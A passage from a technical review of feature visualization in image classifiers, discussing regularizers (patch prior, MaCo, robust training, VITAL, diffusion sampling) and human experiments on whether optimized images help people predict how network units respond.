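The patch prior lies between smoothness penalties and full image generators. Wei, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015) to correct unnatural colours. When they started reconstructions from photographs with shuffled colour channels, the resulting images had very different colours, but their activations after the fifth convolutional layer differed from the original's by less than 1%. The activations in that layer therefore depend little on the overall colours, and a search can end at any of these versions.

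Their regularizer is

R(x) = α‖x‖² + β‖∇x‖² + γ Σ‖x̃_p − d̃_p‖².

The first two terms are the usual squared-norm and smoothness penalties. In the last term, x̃_p is a small patch of the image and d̃_p is the most similar patch in a database of real photographs, both adjusted for average brightness and contrast. The algorithm alternates between finding the best matches and changing the image to fit them.

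To reconstruct photographs, Wei and colleagues built a database of a million 67 × 67-pixel patches and used the network's activations to retrieve suitable ones. For 100 ImageNet photographs, they measured error as the distance between the reconstruction and the original, relative to the size of the original. The error was 0.51 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method starting from noise, 0.45 for the same method starting from the retrieved patches, and 0.32 with the patch prior.

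The patch prior brings the reconstruction closer to the photograph but makes it less faithful to what the layer records. The activations are nearly the same for the differently coloured versions, so most of the improvement in colour must come from the database. A viewer could easily take the natural colours as evidence that the layer had preserved them.

For class images, Wei and colleagues took the patches from photographs of the class itself, so the prior, unlike a blur, contains information about what the class looks like. If most photographs of a class show grass, the database contains patches of grass, and grass in the finished image is weak evidence that the class unit responds to it. But the patches do not determine the overall arrangement, so the pieces of bell pepper remain scattered.

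### Is regularization already an interpretation?

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, objects to the whole approach. An internal state of a network need not correspond to any human concept, and the unconstrained image for it is usually meaningless to people. Regularization makes the image readable by expressing the state in terms of natural images. Offert calls this a "pre-interpretation" because someone has already decided what kind of thing the unit may represent before the viewer interprets the image. Offert recommends representing an internal state with many images instead of one.

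Offert's main example comes from Gabriel Goh, who used the generator method on a network that Yahoo had trained to recognize pornography. The images the network rated least pornographic showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh thought this probably reflected the harmless examples used in training, and Offert sees it as evidence that the model contains a human idea of the opposite of pornography. But the scenery may also come from the generator, which had learned from photographs and may readily draw landscapes. The example therefore supports Offert's warning about regularization more directly than it supports the conclusion about Yahoo's network.

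A regularized image is an interpretation of what a unit detects, but people can test it. If a unit detects fur, it should respond strongly to fur without a dog and weakly to a hairless dog, and anyone with the network can check both. The hypothesis can be right even if the constraints used to make the image suggested it. Those constraints are also explicit, so other researchers can change them and see how the image changes.

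This reply works less well when a unit responds to something people have no word or picture for. A prior based on natural images may replace the pattern the unit responds to with the most similar familiar object. Tests on photographs could show that the familiar description predicts the activation poorly, but they would not provide a better one.

### Fixing the frequency spectrum

Fel and colleagues designed MaCo to make images more natural without a generator. They had visualized all thousand ImageNet classes in a vision transformer with the usual Fourier search, and found that the images contained much more high-frequency energy than photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG. Fixing the strength of each frequency prevents this excess. MaCo's image is

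x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)),

where r holds the average strengths in ImageNet photographs, φ the phases, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. Leaving r fixed halves the number of values to optimize. Fel and colleagues justify the choice with experiments showing that people recognize objects mainly by phase.

MaCo's constraint on the spectrum is fairly weak in one respect, because an image that meets it but has random phases still looks like clouds. But MaCo never relaxes the constraint, so it cannot produce stripes of a single width across the whole image, which would require nearly all the energy at one frequency. If a unit responds best to such stripes, MaCo's image will contain other content too.

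Fel and colleagues made 500 class images for each of three networks and compared MaCo with the Fourier search. Their plausibility score measures how far an image lies from photographs of its class in the network's internal representation. FID, a common score for image generators, compares the whole set of images with real photographs, and lower values are better for both scores.

| Network | Plausibility, MaCo | Plausibility, Fourier | FID, MaCo | FID, Fourier |
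|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 231 | 250 |
| ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 242 | 258 |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 313 | 318 |

Six other classifiers also predicted the class of each image. Depending on the networks involved, they were right for 48% to 97% of the MaCo images and 20% to 64% of the Fourier images, and they were more accurate on the MaCo images in every pairing.

A further experiment on FlexiViT removed parts of each method. The scores are comparable with one another but not with those above.

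| Method | Plausibility | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaCo with random crops and noise | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |
| MaCo with noise only | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
| MaCo with neither | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with its transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Without transformations, fixing the spectrum improves plausibility by only 4% and makes FID slightly worse. Most of MaCo's advantage appears only with its crops and noise, which differ from the transformations used in the Fourier search. Running both searches with the same transformations would show how much the fixed spectrum contributes.

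In the experiment, adding crops and noise to MaCo makes the images more natural but cuts the class score from 11.7 to 5.1. The table would be more useful if it included scores for real photographs, because this loss matters less if photographs of the class score around 5 than if they score around 12.

*VITAL* contains less favourable results for MaCo. ResNet50 assigned only 29% of the MaCo images generated from it to the intended class, compared with 21% of the Fourier images. A CLIP model recognized 13% of the MaCo images and 7% of the Fourier images. These images were 224 pixels wide, whereas Fel and colleagues used 512, and the networks also differed. MaCo did better than the Fourier search in both studies' tests of this type of network, but the size of its advantage evidently depends on the set-up.

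None of these measures directly tests faithfulness. Plausibility and FID scores improve as images become more similar to photographs, and other classifiers are unlikely to recognize a quirk that only the visualized network has. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a misleading cue the network relies on, and that such an image could score worse.

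### Training the network to need less regularization

Another way to avoid the trade-off is to change the network. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks to resist adversarial changes by minimizing

E[max L(x + δ, y)] over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the classification error for an image x of class y. At each training step, an inner search looks for the small change that does the most harm, and the network then learns to classify the changed image correctly. They set ε to 3 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, this is a change of about 2 levels out of 255 in each value.

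The recognizable images obtained without a regularizer are of units in the last hidden layer. For each unit, the search produced the same kind of feature whether it started from noise or from different photographs. The test photographs that activated the units most strongly also showed these features. For comparison, images of units in an ordinary VGG16 were made with random shifts and rotations, and these were much harder to recognize.

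Engstrom and colleagues describe their images as based fully on the model, with no additional bias. This is fair for the robust network's images, but the prior now comes from the training. They chose to train the network to withstand small image changes that people would ignore, which pushes it towards features that people also use.

Pictures made from the robust network do not describe the ordinary one. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of ImageNet test photographs correctly and the robust one 57.9%, so on at least 18% of the photographs the ordinary network was right and the robust one wrong. Under adversarial changes, their accuracies were 0.13% and 35.2%, respectively. The two networks must respond to different things, and the ordinary network may rely on the faint patterns that robust training suppresses. There is also no reason to expect unit 50 in one to match unit 50 in the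 other, because the networks were trained separately.

Robust training is an improvement for anyone willing to use the robust network and accept its lower accuracy. Someone studying an existing network can use a robust version to form hypotheses, but has to test them on the original.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*VITAL* adjusts the image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of a set of reference photographs, instead of maximizing a unit's activation. For each channel, it sorts the activations of the image and of the references and compares the sorted lists. This discourages repetition, because if dogs in the references excite an eye channel at two positions, an image with 20 eyes will have too many high values in that channel.

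The references come from the class being visualized or, for a hidden unit, from the image patches most relevant to it, so they can introduce features that merely occur alongside what the unit detects. *VITAL* gives the example of a bird's beak and the grass behind it. Plain matching would encourage grass in the image for a beak detector. The method reduces this effect by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit, so the faithfulness of the result depends on the accuracy of those estimates. CLIP recognized the class in 67% of *VITAL*'s ResNet50 images, close to the 69% it achieved on real photographs. This confirms that the images are recognizable, but it does not show that the unit responds to everything in them.

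Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the trade-off as an optimization problem. Among all distributions of images q with an average activation of at least m, they look for the one closest to the distribution of natural images p. Measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution departs from another, gives

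q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βa(x)),

where β grows with the required activation. The logarithm is log p(x) + βa(x), the familiar objective. The difference is that Zhou and colleagues draw samples from q instead of taking its highest point, which can be very unlike a typical sample. Under a squared-norm prior alone, for example, the most probable image is uniform grey, but a random sample is static.

Suppose the fur unit's activation depends only on the amount of fur, and 60% of natural images with a given amount of fur show a dog's head. Then 60% of sampled images with that amount of fur will also show one, whereas a search for the single best image could include a head every time.

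Zhou and colleagues approximate this sampling with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by gradually removing the noise. At each step, they also push the image along the gradient of the activation. They compared this method with MaCo on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a vision model, tuning each method to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most. Their method had an average activation of 16.2 and an automatic image-quality score of 0.58, compared with 16.5 and 0.42 for MaCo. So natural-looking images could activate these features strongly.

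In another example, they kept a feature's activation between 16.1 and 17.7 while pulling the image more and more strongly towards a text prompt. The image's content changed greatly, which shows how little a single activation value determines about it. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural patterns that are important for the model. *VITAL* similarly warns that diffusion models may introduce artefacts of their own.

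*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes features using pairs of images. It reconstructs a photograph once with the feature's activation reduced and once with it increased, then bases the description on what changes consistently from one to the other. A dog that appears equally in both versions does not count as evidence, so the prior's contribution partly cancels. It cancels fully only if the two versions differ only in what the feature represents. If the image-generating model has learned that fur and dogs go together, it may strengthen both even when the feature represents only fur.

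### Checks on a finished image

The simplest check is to vary the strength of the constraints and keep the features that persist, much as Yosinski and colleagues recommended comparing their four settings. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a similar rule for restored photographs, that content is well supported if it persists under plausible changes of prior but changes predictably with the observation. In activation maximization, the unit takes the place of the observation, so another useful check is to keep the settings fixed and change the unit. A shape that appears for many unrelated units probably comes from the method.

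Comparing images made with different regularizers can help show which features a unit responds to, but the comparison has to include different kinds of prior. All smoothness penalties weaken fine detail, so if the images made with them all lack it, that is no evidence that the unit ignores it. Similarly, two generators trained on ImageNet may both produce a whole dog even if the unit responds to only part of one.

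Another check is to compare the unit's activation on the finished image, without random transformations, with its highest activation on a large set of photographs. Suppose the best photograph produces an activation of 20. If the optimized image produces only 8, the search has failed or the constraints are too strong, and the photograph is the better example. If the image produces 60, the unit is far outside its usual range. Saving the image when the activation first passes 20 shows whether the same content already appears at a normal activation level.

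Running the prior alone, with the activation term switched off, shows what it can contribute without the unit. A smoothness penalty and a squared-norm penalty lead to uniform grey, so they cannot supply an object by themselves. MaCo's spectrum produces cloud-like patterns. A generator can produce complete objects, and its training data affect which ones are common. In ImageNet, for example, Engstrom and colleagues count 118 of the thousand classes as dogs. For the fur unit, it is useful to compare the optimized images with the generator's own pictures of fur. If heads are as common in both, the heads are not evidence about the unit.

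Editing the image directly tests whether a particular part is needed for the activation. If replacing the dog's head with more fur leaves the activation at 20 or raises it, the head is not needed. The replacement should resemble its surroundings, because a grey rectangle would add edges that might themselves change the activation.

Readers can make some of these comparisons themselves if the researcher publishes images from several settings side by side. A useful set for each unit would include images optimized under weak, moderate and strong hand-designed constraints, one made with a learned prior if available, and the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, each labeled with its activation.

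## Testing whether the images inform people about the unit

How easily people can name what an image shows is not evidence that they understand the unit. For example, if the image for a fur detector shows a clear dog's head, people can recognize the head easily and wrongly conclude that the unit detects dogs' heads.

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to new images, so prediction is a better test. An experimenter can show people optimized images of a unit, ask them to predict its responses to new images, and compare their accuracy with that of people who saw no images or who saw photographs that excite the unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi's 13-person study did not measure prediction, because its participants only chose which of two reconstructions seemed easier to understand.

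### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran such a test on channels of GoogLeNet. In a typical trial, the participant saw nine images optimized to raise a channel's activation and nine optimized to lower it. The participant also saw two photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one, and had to pick the high one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In other trials, photographs with extreme activations replaced the optimized images, or there were no reference images.

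The table includes a later experiment with a different task, described below. The ranges are two standard errors.

| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with optimized images | Correct with photographs | Correct with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, 10 experts | 9 high and 9 low | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | Close to 50% |
| Two photographs, 23 people | 9 high and 9 low | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | Not tested |
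| Two photographs, same 23 people | 1 high | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% | Not tested |
| Covered photographs, 250 crowd workers | 9 high | 67 ± 4% | 66–67% | 60 ± 3% |

Optimized images clearly helped, but people made more than twice as many errors with them as with photographs. Their correct answers also took about 3.7 seconds longer. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that the photographs helped more.

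The second experiment included 13 people without expertise in neural networks, who did about as well as the experts. The score for photographs hardly changed from the first experiment, but the score for optimized images fell by ten points. The channels and participants differed, so the drop could have several causes, but it suggests that the first experiment's 82% was a favourable result for optimized images.

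People's impressions of the optimized images were a poor guide to how well the images helped them make predictions. Before the main trials, participants rated how intuitively the images for three channels explained photographs that excite the same channel. The channels came from a selection that Olah and colleagues had published as particularly interpretable. Ratings varied widely and were neutral on average, although optimized images improved predictions in the main trials. Participants also did not predict significantly better for channels chosen for their clear images than for randomly chosen ones, though only nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were hand-picked.

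The test may favour photographs. The high-activation photograph in each question and the reference photographs all came from the top 110 of 50,000, so a participant could sometimes answer by noticing a general resemblance. Borowski and colleagues reply that people use visualizations to explain how a network responds to natural images, and that the test should reflect this. That justifies the comparison for ordinary use, but optimized images might still be more useful for predicting responses to unusual images.

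### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues had argued that optimization separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. In photographs, a dog's eye nearly always comes with a dog's head, but an optimized image might show the eye alone. If they were right, optimized images should help people predict how the activation changes when something covers the eye.

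In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether the images inform people about a unit by using two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a GoogLeNet channel. A uniform square covered 16% of each copy, placed in one where it reduced the activation most and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The experiment covered 18 randomly chosen channels from nine layers, and a different group of 50 crowd workers saw each of the five kinds of reference images.

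Optimized images raised accuracy by about seven points compared with having no reference images. Photographs helped equally, as did a mixture of five photographs and four optimized images. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

Participants scored 60% without reference images, which shows why 50% can be the wrong baseline. They could guess that a channel responds to the main object, or that covering a patch of plain sky matters little. Always choosing the square that covered the less varied area scored 63%. Three of the researchers also judged which square hid less of the main object, and they averaged 63%. Their majority vote would have scored 70%, slightly more than participants achieved with any reference images.

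This is good evidence that optimized images have no special advantage in the task, but weaker evidence that they contain little causal information. One group saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the region most important to the channel, and its accuracy was still only 66% or 67%, so the task may be hard to solve from any reference images. A square covering 16% of a photograph may also hide both the eye and much of the head, in which case knowing which of them excites the channel would not help.

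### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) reused the two-photograph task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* to test whether larger or more accurate networks are easier to interpret. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, including some trained on 400 million captioned images. They tested 84 random units per network. For each combination of network and reference image type, 63 crowd workers passed the quality checks.

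With photographs as reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Neither the network's size nor the amount of training data made a practically important difference. Optimized images helped less than photographs for every network the researchers tested them on, and people's scores with them tended to be lower for more accurate networks.

That decline may have more to do with the regularizers than with the networks. Researchers had developed the usual settings mainly on GoogLeNet. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best number of steps and weight for the diversity term varied greatly between networks, and sometimes between units in the same layer. They adjusted these two settings for each unit but could not revisit the others. They did not test optimized images of vision transformers, because the usual procedure gave incoherent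 pictures. Ghiasi and colleagues' method gave intelligible pictures only when it added large-scale noise during the search, and Zimmermann and colleagues considered this close to searching at random.

They also made the questions harder for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with captions. They replaced the most strongly activating photographs in the questions with ones around the 99th percentile of a unit's activation, which is still unusually high, and made the low ones correspondingly less extreme. Accuracy fell nearly to 50% when people saw optimized images as examples, and it also dropped sharply when they saw photographs. A few extreme examples of either kind therefore give people only a limited idea of how a unit behaves.

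### Answering by elimination

A participant can sometimes solve the two-photograph task without knowing what excites the unit. If all the low-activation reference images show corn and one of the two photographs does too, the other is probably correct. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters by keeping the low-activation reference images and replacing the high-activation ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what excites it.

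People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. The 2023 scores with informative photographs were 83% and 80%. These are 23 and about 26 points above the baselines, so ViT-B/32 ranks above ResNet-50 once the baselines are subtracted.

The control weakens comparisons between networks, and some of the gain over 50% in earlier studies may reflect elimination. It does not overturn the finding that photographs are more helpful than optimized images. Borowski and colleagues had also tested people with a single high-activation image and no low-activation ones, which removes this shortcut, and people still scored about nine points higher with photographs. The 64% score for optimized images in that condition is probably the cleanest estimate of how much a viewer can learn about extreme photographs from one optimized image.

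### What the experiments leave unknown about regularizers

Borowski and colleagues used the 2017 recipe of Fourier coefficients, uncorrelated colours and random transformations. They maximized whole channels and added a diversity term when they needed several images. The 2021 study used the same procedure. In the 2023 study, the researchers used the highest diversity weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. None of the three studies showed people images of the same units made with different regularizers, so they don't measure how much the choice of regularizer affects prediction.

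Several explanations for the weakness of optimized images are therefore still possible, and they call for different remedies:

- **The constraints removed useful detail.** Weaker constraints should then improve predictions, especially for units that respond to fine texture.
- **The images are too unnatural for people to compare with photographs.** A stronger prior should then help, even if it makes the images less faithful.
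- **The activations are too extreme.** Stopping the search once it matches the best photograph should then help, without any change of regularizer.

In the 2023 study, participants scored significantly higher with optimized images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with those from an ordinary ResNet-50. They scored about 80% with photographs for both networks, so it is unlikely that the robust network's units were just easier. Engstrom and colleagues obtained cleaner pictures from such robust networks, so less noisy images probably do tell people more. But the comparison changed the network, not the regularizer, and photographs were far more helpful than optimized images even for the robust network.

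### Do optimized images take the same path through the network?

A network might reach a high activation for an optimized image in a different way from how it does so for a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on ten randomly chosen classes of GoogLeNet, with ten optimized images per class. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They put the result on a scale where 1 is the average similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is that of two photographs of different classes:

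(s_optimized − s_different) / (s_same − s_different).

For example, if the correlation in some layer were 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.22 between optimized images and photographs of their class, the result would be 0.2.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the result was close to 0. In those layers, an optimized image of a cat resembled cat photographs in its activations about as much as a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third, and some of that rise is expected because the search maximizes the class score at the end of the network.

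A difference in the earliest layers would not matter much, since an image can show a cat with unusual colours or edges. The low similarity in the middle layers is more troubling, because Olah and colleagues had described units there as responding to parts of objects. To check whether any unfamiliar image would give the same result, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs from NINCO, a collection of objects that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. In most layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs of their class, so an ordinary change of subject matter doesn't explain the result.

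The layout of the images might explain part of this result. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position, so the correlation depends on where features appear as well as which ones. ImageNet photographs usually show one object near the centre, whereas optimized images often repeat fragments across the frame. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would separate the effect of layout from the effect of which features appear. The result also covers only class scores in one network, under one set of constraints.

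Researchers could use the path test to compare regularizers, but a high score would not prove that an image is faithful. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass could pass the test even though the cow is irrelevant to the unit. Strong priors would tend to produce such pictures.

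### What a maximum reveals in principle

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a viewer could conclude from perfect optimized images. Suppose the viewer knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and knows both activations. For any other image, the viewer can guess the midpoint and never be off by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of predicting from this information can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any unit, another possible unit has the same two images and activations, but the prediction for it is off by at least half the range on some image. The viewer also can't reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

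The limit applies even to linear units. Take two units that each see two pixels, with values between 0 and 1:

a₁(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

a₂(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

a₁ and a₂ each have a maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and a minimum of 0 when both are black, so their optimized images are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, a₁ is 0.9 and a₂ is 0.1.

The problem in this example comes from the limit on each pixel, which hides how much weight the unit gives that pixel. If the image's norm were fixed instead, as in the 2009 method, the optimized images would reproduce the units' filters, and the viewer could tell the units apart. A viewer who also knew that the unit was linear could then determine it completely from the images and their activations. A different constraint can therefore make an image more informative, but in a deep network no constraint makes one or two images a full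 description of a unit.

The guarantee holds only under strong assumptions. A viewer can predict the activation exactly if the unit is constant or is a linear function of a single number. A viewer who knows that the activation can change only slowly as the pixels change may be able to tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Activations tend to change more slowly in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which fits the better results for the robust ResNet-50.

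These worst-case results don't contradict the experiments in which people did better than chance, because training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. A person who guesses that a unit with a furry image detects fur will often be right, but we lack a way to know in advance for which units such a guess will be right. The same reasoning applies to photographs, since two units can share the nine photographs that activate them most and still respond differently to the tenth.

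If simple units are more predictable, people should find them easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units from the 2023 study by measuring how much the gradient changed direction during the search. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps were somewhat easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the turning angle and people's scores. A second measure, based on how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to the scores. They regard the evidence as preliminary.

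The discussion above concerns networks that nobody has tampered with. Someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead people, while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### Optimized images as sources of hypotheses

Olah and colleagues did not expect feature visualization to be sufficient by itself and recommended combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues likewise call optimized images useful for exploration but advise against using them to confirm a conclusion. On this view, an image only has to suggest something worth testing. An investigator who has the network can test the suggestion by running the network on thousands of photographs, so a wrong guess does little harm.

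In Nguyen and colleagues' captioning example, optimized images of branches without birds suggested an association between branches and birds, which an edited photograph then confirmed. Photographs alone might not have suggested it, because they would have shown both the bird and the branch.

More generally, extreme images can separate features that photographs show together, such as a bird's feathers and its beak. None of the experiments with people tested this advantage much, because the questions always used photographs, whole or partly covered. A fairer test would include images of feathers without a bird, and of a bird with its feathers digitally replaced by another texture.

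This defence still needs evidence, because the prediction experiments did not measure how often optimized images lead to a correct hypothesis that photographs would not have suggested. The experiments do suggest that photographs are the better starting point for anyone who wants to know how a unit responds to photographs. The mixed condition of the 2021 study came closest to testing whether optimized images add useful information. People did no better with both kinds of image than with photographs alone, but this was in the covering task, where no reference images helped much.

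### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have made optimized images more recognizable, but there is little evidence on whether they improve people's predictions about the unit. *VITAL* reports a user study in which its images were more understandable than those of earlier methods. The methods differ in their objectives as well as their constraints, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one regularizer.

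Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that are harder to solve by elimination. They showed people a MaCo image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly excite it, and heatmaps marking where in each photograph it is active. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Clicking a spot of average activation scored 50, and clicking the strongest spot scored 100. In the other task, participants described the feature in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which partly avoids the problem of interpreting neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

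The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. The median score in the clicking task was 86 for a transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs and 71 for DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features (average rating 3.68) and agreed least about what they were. The confidence ratings for the six models were close together, so their exact order may not mean much, but confidence was a poor substitute for a test of understanding.

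Because everyone saw the MaCo image together with the photographs and heatmaps, the results do not show whether the MaCo image helped. The best available comparisons of optimized images with photographs are therefore still those from 2020 to 2023, which all used variants of the 2017 recipe. The clicking task would be well suited to a new comparison, in which separate groups could see photographs alone, optimized images alone, or both. The optimized images could be made with each constraint applied at several strengths. Another group would see optimized images of an unrelated feature, to measure how well people guess without useful information.
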